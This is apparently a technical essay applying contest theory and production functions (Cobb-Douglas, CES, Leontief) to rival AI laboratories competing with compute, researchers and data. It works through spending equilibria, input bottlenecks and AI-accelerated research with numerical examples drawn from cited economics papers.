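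A modeller can also multiply inputs without making any of them indispensable. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, analyse a contest in which output is proportional to (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are two efforts. If a rival sets one effort to zero, that factor equals 1, so its output stays above zero. For data, the 1 could represent the public web, which a laboratory can use without buying data.

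Addition has the opposite weakness. If inputs added up, a laboratory with no compute would still win 29 per cent of the time against a fully equipped rival, and at σ = 2 it would win 14 per cent of the time. Nobody trains a frontier model without chips, so compute and researchers, as broad categories, can't be this easy to substitute for each other over the whole range.

Addition makes more sense within research labour, where an AI system may do the same task as a person. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model contests such as hiring tests in which performance is the sum of creative effort, which is more productive for experts, and mechanistic effort, which AI makes more productive. Once AI is good enough, all contestants rely on mechanistic effort and the results no longer show who is an expert. If the two efforts were multiplied instead, dropping creative effort would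 reduce performance to zero. Qiu and colleagues compared their theory with nearly 1,500 scripts from competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, and found that stronger contestants used more creative techniques but about the same number of mechanistic ones. The competitions predate ChatGPT, so the data cannot show whether AI displaces creative effort.

### When a different function gives the same contest

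Changing the function sometimes changes only the notation. Giebe and Gürtler study tournaments in which output depends on effort and luck, and the rival with the highest output wins. If output is effort times luck, taking logarithms turns it into log effort plus log luck. Logarithms preserve order, so the same rival wins. The multiplicative tournament is therefore the same game as an additive one with effort and luck measured in logarithms.

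This works only if the modeller also relabels the costs and the distribution of luck. If a unit of effort costs 1, raising log effort from 0 to 1 costs 1.72, and raising it from 1 to 2 costs 4.67. Laboratories buy chips at a price per chip, so the equivalence does not justify replacing a Cobb-Douglas function with an additive one while keeping the same prices.

Giebe and Gürtler prove that a contest with several efforts is equivalent to an additive one only if the rate at which any two variables, including luck, replace each other doesn't depend on a third. If output is composite effort times luck θ, compute replaces luck at the rate θ · s/K, where K is compute and s is its input share. Under Cobb-Douglas, s is always 0.6, so the contest meets the condition. Under any other CES function, s also depends on how many researchers and how much data the laboratory has, so the contest doesn't meet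 it. Moving σ away from 1 therefore changes the strategic problem. Giebe and Gürtler do count CES functions among the equivalent ones, but those functions combine a single effort with luck.

Even when two functions are equivalent, the best way to divide the prize money can differ. For example, a sponsor may want as much effort as possible from three or more contestants, with luck following an exponential distribution. If output is effort plus luck, every division that gives nothing to the contestant in last place works equally well, but if output is effort times luck, the sponsor should give all the money to the winner.

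### Separate battles instead of a composite

A modeller could also let rivals compete on each input separately instead of combining them. In *Contests with Multi-tasking*, Clark and Konrad (2007) proposed a contest with several dimensions in which the prize goes to whoever wins a certain number of them. The organiser needs to know only how many dimensions each competitor won.

In the running example, this gives three battles, over compute, researchers and data, and the laboratory that wins at least two wins the contest. A laboratory with half its rival's compute that is level on the other inputs wins the compute battle a third of the time and the contest 41.7 per cent of the time, close to the 39.8 per cent it gets under Cobb-Douglas. But the battles all count equally, while data has a share of only 0.1 in the Cobb-Douglas composite. A laboratory that has twice its rival's data and is level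 on the rest therefore wins 58.3 per cent of the time with battles and 51.7 per cent with the composite. With no compute and the other inputs level, a laboratory would still win a quarter of the time under the battle model.

Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, solve the case in which one rival has lower costs than the other. They show that if decisiveness in each of n battles is at most 2/(n + 1), there is exactly one equilibrium, and each rival spreads its effort evenly over the battles. With three battles the limit is 0.5, and above it, if the rivals are unequal enough, majority rule may leave no equilibrium in which both choose their spending without randomising. Majority rule also magnifies an advantage. At r = 0.5, a firm whose effort costs half as much as its rival's wins each battle 58.6 per cent of the time, but wins at least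 two out of three 62.7 per cent of the time. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2006 result by Tilman Klumpp and Mattias Polborn that rivals spend less in total when the battles take place one after another, because an early winner gains momentum.

Fan and colleagues' examples are American states in a presidential election, patents in a lawsuit, and firms' R&D in different technologies. In each example, something other than the rivals' total effort decides every battle separately. That could describe AI companies that compete for programmers, scientists and advertisers as separate markets. It doesn't describe the inputs to a single model, because having the most chips isn't a win in itself, and a laboratory's chips beyond its rival's total still help its research. A modeller can also combine the two approaches by letting composite effort decide the battle in each market.

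Laboratories compete for inputs in one sense, because they divide a limited supply. Stephenson (2024), in *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields*, models rivals who each split a fixed budget among several prizes, receive a share of each, and combine the shares with a CES function in which the prizes are complements. A rival with no share of one prize gets nothing overall. With two equal rivals, two equally valuable prizes and σ = 0.5, if one rival gets two thirds of the first prize and the other gets two thirds of the second, each ends up with 4/9, less than the half they would have had by splitting both prizes evenly.

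In equilibrium, every rival divides its budget in proportion to the values of the prizes, regardless of σ or how sensitive the battles are. If the prizes were the supplies of compute, researchers and data, with values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a laboratory with its budget of 25 would spend 15 on compute, 7.5 on researchers and 2.5 on data. But Stephenson's model fixes budgets before the contest starts, so it can't be used to work out how much a race makes laboratories spend.

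### Halving compute

Suppose that, in the composite, one laboratory loses some of its compute while its other inputs and its rival stay at the base point.

| Function | Z after losing 10% of compute | Z after losing half | Chance of winning after losing half | Compute's input share after losing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.940 | 0.70 | 41.2% | 0.43 |
| CES, σ = 2 | 0.939 | 0.68 | 40.5% | 0.51 |
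| Cobb-Douglas | 0.939 | 0.66 | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.63 | 38.5% | 0.75 |
| Leontief | 0.900 | 0.50 | 33.3% | 1.00 |

After a 10 per cent loss, everything but Leontief gives practically the same answer. The reason is that these functions all have the same slope at the base point, where compute's share is 0.6, and differ only in how they curve away from it. In logarithms,

log Z ≈ 0.6 · log k + 0.12 · ρ · (log k)²

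and σ comes in only through ρ in the last term, which is tiny when k is near 1. Going from σ = 2 to σ = 0.5 changes composite effort by about 0.2 per cent after a 10 per cent loss of compute. Nobody measures research effort that precisely, so the ordinary ups and downs of a laboratory's chip supply can't show which function is right.

Even when a laboratory loses half its compute, its chance of winning differs by only two percentage points between σ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Getting σ wrong within that range matters less here than getting compute's share wrong. With a share of 0.4 instead of 0.6, Cobb-Douglas gives a 43.1 per cent chance instead of 39.8. The functions give very different results only when the shortage is severe. With a tenth of its compute left, a laboratory keeps 35 per cent of its composite effort at σ = 2 but 16 per cent at σ = 0.5.

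Cobb-Douglas is therefore a reasonable default for rivals with similar input mixes and changes of a few tens of per cent, and it is the easiest function to solve. The Leontief function is a poor choice for small changes because it allows no other input to make up for a shortfall.

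## Solving for spending and winning odds when every input can be bought

When two rival laboratories can each buy as much compute, research labour and data as they like, each has three quantities to choose. The contest is easier to solve by first finding the cheapest way to produce a given amount of composite effort, then choosing how much effort to produce. Putting the Cobb-Douglas composite straight into the success function would mean solving six equations at once. Lagerlöf (2017), in *Hybrid All-Pay and Winner-Pay Contests*, recommends the two-step method because it leaves each contestant only one thing to choose in the second step. He contrasts it with an earlier analysis by Melkoyan, who put the function straight in and had to rely partly on numerical simulations to check that his solution was a maximum. Arbatskaya and Mialon also solve their contest in two steps.

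### The cheapest mix of inputs

A laboratory gets the most for its money when the last dollar adds the same amount of effort whichever input it buys. With the running example's input shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it should therefore spend 60 per cent of its budget on compute, 30 per cent on researchers and 10 per cent on data. Under Cobb-Douglas the input shares are fixed, so this split is best at any prices. If compute becomes twice as expensive, the laboratory still spends 60 per cent of its budget on it and gets half as much compute per dollar.

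Unit cost is the least money a laboratory needs to produce one unit of composite effort. At the base point, 25 buys one unit. Let q with a subscript K, L or D be the price of compute, researchers or data as a multiple of its base price, and let A be the quality of the laboratory's algorithms. Then

c = 25 · q_K^0.6 · q_L^0.3 · q_D^0.1 / A

If rival 2 pays double for compute and everything else stays the same, its unit cost is 25 · 2^0.6 = 37.9, or 1.52 times rival 1's. If it kept buying inputs in the old proportions, a unit would cost 40, so it saves 2.1 per unit by using less compute and more of the other inputs.

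The composite has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles effort. The unit cost c is therefore the same for small and large laboratories, and Z units of effort cost c · Z.

### The contest in money

Let m₁ and m₂ be the two laboratories' total spending. Rival 1 produces m₁/c₁ units of composite effort and rival 2 produces m₂/c₂, so rival 1's odds of winning are

p₁/p₂ = (m₁/m₂)ʳ · (c₂/c₁)ʳ

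The last factor measures rival 1's cost advantage. Call it Θ. If the laboratories spend equal amounts, rival 1's odds are simply Θ.

They do spend equal amounts. If rival 1 raises its spending by a small percentage, its odds rise by r times that percentage, and its chance of winning rises by r · p₁ · p₂ times that percentage. (At even odds and r = 1, one per cent more effort adds a quarter of a percentage point.) Rival 1 should keep spending until the gain from one more per cent, r · p₁ · p₂ · V, equals the cost of one more per cent, m₁. Rival 2's calculation is the same with the two chances in the opposite order, which doesn't change their product. So

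m₁ = m₂ = r · p₁ · p₂ · V.

Since spending is equal, p₁ = Θ/(1 + Θ) and p₂ = 1/(1 + Θ). Substituting these gives

m₁ = m₂ = rVΘ/(1 + Θ)²

This is Arbatskaya and Mialon's result. They write α instead of r and define Θ from rival 2's side, but replacing Θ with 1/Θ leaves the spending formula unchanged. Each rival's spending on an input is its total spending times that input's share. Rival 1's average gain is p₁V − m₁, and rival 2's is p₂V − m₂.

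Rival 2, the laboratory with the disadvantage, spends as much as rival 1. It gets less effort for each dollar, but a given percentage rise in its effort raises its chance of winning by as much as the same percentage rise does for rival 1. This equal spending depends on there being only two rivals, who value the prize equally.

Only the ratio of unit costs affects the result, so an advantage in one input can cancel a disadvantage in another. If rival 2 paid double for compute but a quarter as much for researchers, Θ would be 2^0.6 · 0.25^0.3 = 1, and each laboratory would win half the time. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that for a given r, rivals spend the most when they are evenly matched, and spend less the more unequal they are overall.

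### Doubling the price of compute

When rival 2's compute is twice as expensive and r = 1, Θ is 1.52 and rival 1 wins 60 per cent of the time. Each laboratory spends 24 instead of 25, with 14.4 going to compute, 7.2 to researchers and 2.4 to data. They buy the same amounts of researchers and data, but rival 2 gets half as much compute. Rival 2 therefore wins 39.8 per cent of the time, the same as a laboratory that lost half its compute while its rival stayed at the base point.

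The price rise hurts rival 2 more than the change in the odds suggests. Its expected profit, the average amount it keeps after costs, falls from 25 to 15.8, a loss of about 37 per cent. Rival 1's expected profit rises from 25 to 36.3. Of that 11.3 gain, 1 comes from lower spending and the rest from winning more often.

With r = 1.5, the same price difference has a larger effect. Θ rises to 2^0.9 = 1.87, and rival 1 wins 65 per cent of the time. Each laboratory spends 34.1, against 37.5 if both paid the same price for compute. Rival 1 keeps 31 on average. Rival 2 wins 34.9 per cent of the time, so it keeps only 0.8 on average, down from 12.5 before the price rise.

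### Why adding an input can make the contest more decisive

In Arbatskaya and Mialon's version of the contest, each input has its own exponent, and the sum of the exponents, α, replaces r. Two equal rivals each spend αV/4, so rent dissipation is α/2. With exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, α is 1 and dissipation is one half, as before.

Suppose a modeller adds a fourth input, training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise), with an exponent of 0.2. The sum of the exponents rises to 1.2, each laboratory spends 30 instead of 25, and rent dissipation rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Spending on the first three inputs stays at 15, 7.5 and 2.5, and the extra 5 goes to environments. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that another input raises total spending unless one rival is much better at it than the other. The same condition governs the effect of banning an input.

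In a composite with constant returns, by contrast, the shares must add up to 1, so adding a fourth input reduces the shares of the others. If environments have the same weight relative to the rest as before, their share is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, and the shares of compute, researchers and data fall to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.08. With r still at 1, each laboratory spends the same total as it did with three inputs, 25. Of this, 12.5 goes to compute, 6.3 to researchers, 2.1 to data and 4.2 to environments.

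The two versions use the same mathematics, because each exponent in the first is r times the input's share in the second, the composite version. They differ on whether r should rise when the model includes more kinds of input. A modeller can settle this by asking how much a laboratory's odds would improve if it doubled every input. In the composite version the odds double, however many inputs there are. In the first version, with four inputs and exponents adding up to 1.2, they rise by a factor of 2.3.

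If environments were already part of the data budget, listing them separately can't change how laboratories compete, so the composite version is right. The exponents would then have to be smaller, because otherwise splitting one input into two would raise predicted spending. With equal exponents of 0.3, for example, Arbatskaya and Mialon's solution works for up to six inputs but not for seven, because the sum would exceed 2. If environments are a new way to compete that laboratories couldn't use before, r could be higher, but that would need separate evidence. The composite version is safer because it separates how research works, which the shares describe, from how much a lead in research improves the odds of winning, which r describes.

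Returns to scale have the same effect as r. If crowding made composite effort grow only as the square root of spending, each contestant would spend 12.5 in a contest with r = 1, the same as in one with r = 0.5 and constant returns. Someone who sees only spending figures therefore can't tell crowding from a lower r.

### Other ways of combining the inputs

Nothing in the second step depends on Cobb-Douglas. The argument needs only that cost be proportional to effort, and that is true of any composite with constant returns, including every CES function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, therefore affects total spending and the odds only through unit cost. With the base point of the running example, the CES unit cost is

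c = 25 · (0.6 · q_K^(1−σ) + 0.3 · q_L^(1−σ) + 0.1 · q_D^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

When σ = 0, the Leontief case, this is a plain weighted average of the prices. If all prices are at their base values, c is 25 for every σ. Two laboratories with equal prices therefore spend 25 each whether their inputs are substitutes or complements.

The table shows what happens when the price of rival 2's compute doubles and r = 1.

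| Function | Rival 2's unit cost, as a multiple of rival 1's | Rival 1's chance of winning | Each laboratory spends | Compute's part of rival 2's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.00 | 50.0% | 25.0 | 0% |
| CES, σ = 2 | 1.43 | 58.8% | 24.2 | 43% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.52 | 60.2% | 23.9 | 60% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.56 | 60.9% | 23.8 | 68% |
| Leontief | 1.60 | 61.5% | 23.7 | 75% |

Leaving out the additive case, rival 1's chance of winning varies by less than three percentage points, but the mix of spending varies much more. At σ = 2, rival 2 responds to the higher price by cutting compute to 43 per cent of its budget, while a laboratory with a Leontief function has to raise it to 75 per cent. An observer would therefore learn far more about σ from how a laboratory's mix changed after such a price change than from who won. In the additive case, rival 2 stops buying chips altogether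 and loses nothing by it, which is absurd.

In the Leontief case, doubling the price of compute hurts a laboratory less than halving its supply. A laboratory that loses half its compute and keeps paying for researchers it can't use wins a third of the time. One that pays double for compute can cut its staff in proportion to its chips, and wins 38.5 per cent of the time.

### When the formulas fail

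With r = 1.9 and rival 2's compute still at double the price, Θ is 2.20. The formulas give spending of 40.8 each and a 68.8 per cent chance of winning for rival 1. This solution fails because rival 2 collects only 31.2 on average, so it loses 9.6 and would do better to spend nothing.

Rival 2 would do better by staying out than at 40.8, but the usual calculus check doesn't show this. The first derivative of its profit is zero there and the second is negative, so small changes in either direction make it worse off. Arbatskaya and Mialon's proof tests both the second derivative and whether profits are non-negative. When α is above 1, the second-derivative test requires only that Θ, measured from either side, be below (α + 1)/(α − 1), which is 3.2 at α = 1.9. Non-negative profits require Θ to be between α − 1 and 1/(α − 1), or between 0.9 and 1.11 at α = 1.9. A Θ of 2.20 meets only the first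 condition.

A laboratory's average gain is its chance of winning times V, minus r · p₁ · p₂ · V. For rival 2, this is positive only if p₂ is above (r − 1)/r. He and colleagues find the same floor for every active contestant when r is above 1. A modeller can therefore check a solution by comparing the weaker laboratory's chance of winning with this floor. At r = 1.5 the floor is 33.3 per cent and rival 2's chance is 34.9 per cent, so the solution narrowly holds. At r = 1.9 the floor is 47.4 per cent and rival 2's chance is 31.2 per cent, so the solution fails.

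| Decisiveness r | Lowest chance at which the weaker laboratory still competes | Largest ratio of unit costs | Largest ratio of compute prices, other prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | none | none |
| 1.25 | 20% | 3.03 | 6.35 |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 1.59 | 2.16 |
| 1.75 | 42.9% | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 47.4% | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |

At r = 1.9, the simple solution holds only up to about a 10 per cent difference in the price of compute.

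When the condition fails, no pair of fixed budgets is stable. Suppose rival 2 spends 47. Rival 1's best reply is about 43, but once rival 1 spends more than 33, rival 2 is better off with nothing. If rival 2 spends nothing, rival 1 needs to spend almost nothing to win, and then rival 2 can come back cheaply. An equilibrium still exists, but it involves chance. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, sets out the cases, drawing on work by Christian Ewerhart. Sahm's rivals value the prize differently instead of having different unit costs, but this is the same problem, because a laboratory that pays 1.52 times as much for effort behaves like one that pays the normal price and values the prize at 66 instead of 100. With ω as the ratio of the two values, here 0.66, the threshold r̄ solves

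r̄ = 1 + ω^r̄

and comes to about 1.53. Up to that point each laboratory chooses a fixed budget. Between r̄ and 2, the equilibrium is "semi-mixed", with one rival choosing a fixed budget and the other randomising. Above 2, the average spending and the chances of winning are the same as in an all-pay auction, where the higher effort always wins.

In the example at r = 1.9, rival 1 always spends 33, while rival 2 spends 47 about 70 per cent of the time and otherwise stays out. Rival 1 wins 67 per cent of the time and nets 34 on average, while rival 2 breaks even. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proved that the equilibrium is unique when r is at most 2. The simple formulas put rival 1's chance of winning at 68.8 per cent, which is nearly right, but overstated each side's average spending by almost a quarter.

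The randomness is more naturally read as rival 1 having to choose a budget without knowing whether rival 2 will commit to the next generation, since companies don't decide at random whether to build a frontier model.

When the rivals are unequal enough, making the contest more decisive (raising r) also does not always increase total spending. Sahm's results imply that total spending in the example rises with r to a peak of about 69 at r = 1.53, then falls to 66 at r = 2 and stays there. With equal rivals, it would keep rising to 100. If rival 2's unit cost were more than about 3.6 times rival 1's, spending would peak before r̄, while both rivals still chose fixed budgets.

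### More laboratories, and payments at different times

With three laboratories, the result that everyone spends the same does not hold even at r = 1. Suppose two laboratories pay the normal price for compute and the third pays double. The first two each spend 24.5 and win 43.1 per cent of the time, while the third spends 11.9 and wins 13.8 per cent. Against just one of them, it would have won 39.8 per cent of the time. At r = 1 the weaker of two laboratories always spends something, but the third laboratory here would leave the race if it paid 3.2 times as much for compute as the others, because its unit cost would then be twice theirs.

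Above r = 1, a laboratory's spending can drop to zero suddenly instead of gradually, and which laboratories drop out may be arbitrary. If three identical laboratories compete at r = 1.9, each has a one-third chance of winning, below the floor of 47.4 per cent. Two of them can race, spending 47.5 each, while the third does best to stay out, but any of the three could be the one left out. He and colleagues handle this by trying each possible set of active contestants, solving for total output, and checking that nobody in the set would rather leave and nobody outside it would rather enter. The number of sets doubles with each contestant whose exponent is between 1 and 2, so this becomes intractable for large crowds such as Bitcoin miners. Five AI laboratories give only 32 sets to try, and He and colleagues have published a Python module that does the search.

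The solution also assumes that each laboratory chooses all its inputs at once, without seeing its rival's choices. But laboratories sign contracts for data centres well before they hire the people who will use them, and the press reports many of those contracts. *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2012) found that rivals spend less in total when they choose long-run inputs first and see each other's choices before choosing the rest. In the doubled-price example at r = 1, if both laboratories commit to compute first, rival 1 raises its compute spending from 14.4 to 15.4 and rival 2 cuts its own to 12.5. Rival 1's chance of winning rises from 60 to 63 per cent, and total spending falls from 47.9 to 46.5. Rival 1 gains from building early because a wider gap discourages both laboratories from spending much on researchers later. With equal prices, neither has this motive,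 and each spends 25 in either order.

Some of a laboratory's costs depend on whether it wins. Stock makes up much of the pay at companies like Anthropic, and it would be worth less if the company fell behind. Lagerlöf studies contests in which contestants pay for some inputs only if they win, as when a city promises to build new stadiums if it gets the Olympic Games. Total spending is always lower than when everyone pays for everything up front, because the promised payments reduce the value of winning. If both laboratories in the example, with equal prices and r = 1, paid their researchers only if they won, each would promise them 13.0 and spend 15.2 up front on compute and data. Each would spend 21.7 on average instead of 25.

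Actual stock falls between the two cases, since shares in the laboratory that comes second usually keep some value. Paying in stock complicates the first step of the method, because the expected cost of a promise depends on how likely the laboratory is to have to keep it. A weak laboratory can promise generously at little expected cost, so the modeller can't calculate its unit cost without knowing its chance of winning.

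## Finding the bottleneck when an input cannot be increased

A laboratory often can't buy more of an input within a few months at any price. Its data centre has a fixed power supply, new chips may be a year away, and few people have already led the training of a frontier model. The laboratory then needs to know how much the shortage lowers its chance of winning, and whether spending more on the other inputs can make up for it.

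### How decisive a fixed input is

The decisiveness of compute is r · s_K, where s_K is compute's input share. In a CES composite the share itself depends on how much compute the laboratory has:

s_K = 0.6 · (k/Z)^ρ

Increasing k, compute relative to the base point, lowers compute's share when ρ is negative and raises it when ρ is positive. If a laboratory has ten times its base compute and everything else is unchanged, its compute share is 0.13 at σ = 0.5, 0.6 under Cobb-Douglas and 0.83 at σ = 2.

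The inputs' shares add up to 1, so their decisiveness always adds up to r. When compute complements the other inputs and runs short, it becomes more decisive, and the combined decisiveness of researchers and data falls by the same amount.

### Losing nine tenths of the compute

Suppose one laboratory in the running example loses 90 per cent of its compute while its rival stays at the base point. The first laboratory then increases both its researchers and its data tenfold.

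| Function | Z with a tenth of the compute | Chance of winning | Z with ten times the researchers and data as well | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2 | 0.35 | 25.8% | 2.1 | 67.9% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.25 | 20.1% | 0.63 | 38.7% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 0.16 | 13.5% | 0.17 | 14.2% |
| Leontief | 0.10 | 9.1% | 0.10 | 9.1% |

The extra researchers and data would cost 90 at base prices, nearly the whole prize, so no sensible laboratory would buy them. The exercise only shows what they could achieve. They more than offset the loss of compute at σ = 2 and partly offset it under Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.5 they do almost nothing, because losing compute cuts the combined decisiveness of researchers and data from 0.4 to about 0.06, and increasing them tenfold cuts it further, to below 0.01.

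When ρ is negative, composite effort has a ceiling that no amount of the other inputs can lift:

maximum Z = k · 0.6^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the compute, the ceiling on the laboratory's effort is 0.167, so it would win only 14.3 per cent of the time even with unlimited researchers and data.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, has the same calculation for a laboratory with fixed compute and unlimited AI researchers, with equal weight on the two inputs. The laboratory could progress at most 2 times as fast as today at σ = 0.5, 4 times at 0.67 and 32 times at 0.83. In the running example, σ = 0.83 puts the ceiling at 1.3, so a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute could in principle overtake it, but ten times the researchers and data would only get it to 0.40.

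These ceilings are extrapolations. Forethought notes that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and that nobody has tested the CES formula over changes of several orders of magnitude. The time allowed for adjustment also matters. Forethought borrows the growth economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that extra workers help little at first, because production methods suit the old mix of inputs, and help more once people invent methods that suit the new one. On this hypothesis, a laboratory that lost some of its chips this month would face a low σ at first, and σ would rise as its staff learned to work with fewer. Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from strong substitutes to almost perfect complements, depending on how they measure compute.

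### What to spend on everything else

With compute fixed, a laboratory can still choose how much to spend on researchers and data. The spending rule is the same as when it could buy everything, except that it now includes only the share of the inputs the laboratory can still buy:

spending on researchers and data = r · p₁ · p₂ · V · (1 − s_K)

Because p₁, p₂ and s_K depend on what both laboratories spend, the modeller has to solve the two laboratories' equations together. The table does this for r = 1 when one laboratory has 1.5 units of compute, its rival has 15, and both have already paid for them. Before the loss, each spent 10 on researchers and data. (The Leontief row needs a separate calculation because the function has a kink.)

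| Function | Laboratory short of compute spends | Rival spends | Short laboratory's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2 | 16.5 | 8.6 | 34.4% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 6.4 | 6.4 | 20.1% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 14.1% |
| Leontief | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0% |

A laboratory that cannot get more chips should hire more researchers if they can replace chips. If they can't, it should lay off most of its staff, and its rival can also spend less because the contest has become one-sided.

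In the Leontief case, the scarce input alone determines effort. At the base point's proportions, 1.5 units of compute are only enough to use 0.75 units of researchers and 0.25 units of data. A laboratory that kept its staff and data budget would spend 10 on those two inputs and waste 9. The rival, facing such a weak opponent, leaves a tenth of its own chips idle because hiring people to use them would cost more than it would gain.

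The two sides can be short of different inputs. If one laboratory has half the compute it needs and the other has half the researchers it needs, each has a composite effort of 0.5 and wins half the time. The first would pay a lot for more chips, which the second couldn't use.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 forecasting model, treats compute as the only bottleneck. Progress in algorithms depends on the compute devoted to experiments and on how good the algorithms already are, but not on research labour. The stated reasons are that this assumption is plausible and keeps the forecast simple. In a contest built on it, a laboratory could double its research staff without changing its odds of winning.

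### Teams with a weakest member

Economists have studied the Leontief rule in contests between teams, where the member who makes the least effort determines the team's chances of winning. A laboratory's managers buy every input, so they can keep the proportions right. But in an alliance, such as one between a cloud company that supplies chips and a developer that supplies researchers, each partner pays for its own contribution and chooses its size.

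Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, found that the member who values the prize least limits each team's effort. Suppose the two partners in alliance A value winning at 100 and 60, while both partners in alliance B value it at 80. At r = 1, the partner in A who values winning at 100 would like both to put in about 25. The other puts in only 14.7, and anything the first added beyond that would achieve nothing. The partners in B put in 19.6 each. Alliance A wins 43 per cent of the time, although the prize is worth 160 in total to each alliance.

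Nobody free-rides in this equilibrium, because a partner that does less holds back the whole alliance. But the partners could also get stuck at a lower level of effort, or at zero, since neither gains by raising its contribution alone. Lee shows that only one equilibrium survives if members can agree to change their efforts together. Keener members also have a reason to subsidise the others. In alliance A, one more unit of effort from each partner is worth 1.67 to the keener one, which pays 1 for its own unit, so it could offer its partner up to 0.67 to match it.

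Laboratory experiments support the cooperative outcome. In Sheremeta (2011), *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, each team had one player who valued the prize highly and two who valued it less. Under the weakest-link rule, there was almost no free riding and all three players made similar efforts. However, Bosco, Gilli and Sorrentino (2024) analyse a theoretical case in which nobody makes any effort in the only equilibrium that is robust to players having incomplete information about the contest.

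Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2013), in *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts*, found that complementary inputs do not cure free riding. They replaced the weakest-link rule with a CES function. If the members of each team are alike, σ has no effect on the equilibrium. When two partners make equal efforts, one per cent more from either raises the team's output by half a per cent, whatever σ is. Each still bears the full cost of its own effort while its partner shares the benefit. If both alliances consisted of partners who value the prize at 80, each partner would put in 10 under any such function, compared with 20 under the exact weakest-link rule if partners coordinated.

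If the members differ in how keen they are to win, stronger complementarity makes their efforts more alike but lowers the alliance's chance of winning. The formulas in Kolmar and Rommeswinkel's *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts* (2010), an earlier version of the work, give the size of the effect for alliance A. At σ = 2, the keener partner puts in 2.8 times as much as the other, and A wins half the time against B. At σ = 0.5, the keener partner puts in only 1.3 times as much, and A wins 48.8 per cent of the time. If their efforts added together, so that the keener partner could do the other's job, that partner would do all the work and A would win 55.6 per cent of the time.

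### When some research tasks cannot be sped up

The bottleneck may be a task instead of an input. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a long list of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and combines the results with a CES function. Jones mostly uses the equivalent of σ = 0.5, which is about what an earlier study he co-authored found for the median field of science and technology. That study varied the people on research teams, not the machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

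Jones then considers what happens if machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. If machines start with a third of the research budget, progress speeds up by a factor of only 2.25, because people still have to do everything else. The factor falls to 1.44 if AI performs only half of the machine tasks and the rest need things like microscopes and buildings.

Jones holds the budget fixed but lets the research team grow. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the third of the budget that paid for them goes to researchers, whose number rises by a factor of 1.5. The faster machine tasks contribute another factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 2.25. A laboratory that can't find more senior researchers gets only the 1.5 from faster machine tasks. If composite effort rises in the same proportion and the rival's effort doesn't change, the laboratory wins 60 per cent of the time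 at r = 1, compared with 69 per cent if it could also hire.

Better machines also make further improvements in machines less valuable. For small changes, Jones finds that a 1 per cent improvement in machines speeds up progress by a percentage equal to their share of spending. With a share of a third and r = 1, the decisiveness of machine quality is 0.33. After a tenfold improvement, the share falls to 14 per cent and the decisiveness to 0.14.

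Giving machines more of the human tasks has a much larger effect than making them more productive at the tasks they already do, because the human tasks are the bottleneck. In Jones's model, infinitely productive machines produce at most a 4-fold acceleration if they take over a quarter of the human tasks, and at most a 225-fold acceleration if they take over 90 per cent. Even infinitely productive machines cannot produce a tenfold acceleration until they take over about half. If they take over 80 per cent, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough for a tenfold acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 model in which research tasks are also complements, separates two effects of better AI, which produces more research from each unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

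Jones expects extremely capable AI to bring enormous gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research could belong to either group. Much of it is programming, but the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the time needed to run experiments to limit progress even if AI supplied abundant labour. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed their uncertainty. If they are right, compute is the fixed input and experiments are the tasks that are hard to speed up.

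### Testing for the bottleneck

The most direct test is what a laboratory would pay for a little more of each input. For compute, the most it should pay per unit is

V · r · p₁ · p₂ · s_K / K

where K is the amount it already has. At the base point this comes to 100 · 0.25 · 0.6/15 = 1, which is the price. After the loss of nine tenths of the compute, with the other inputs unchanged, the values are:

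| Function | Worth of one more unit of compute | Worth of one more unit of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2 | 4.1 | 1.30 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.07 |
| Leontief | 5.5 | 0 |

In every row, the laboratory would pay far more than the market price for chips, which is how owners of a scarce input earn high profits. A high bid for chips therefore shows that chips are scarce, but not that more researchers wouldn't help. An observer also has to check whether the laboratory is trying to hire. Even then, the bottleneck can be hard to identify. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term compute while hiring fast, but it needed chips for its customers as well as for research, so neither fact isolates the research bottleneck.

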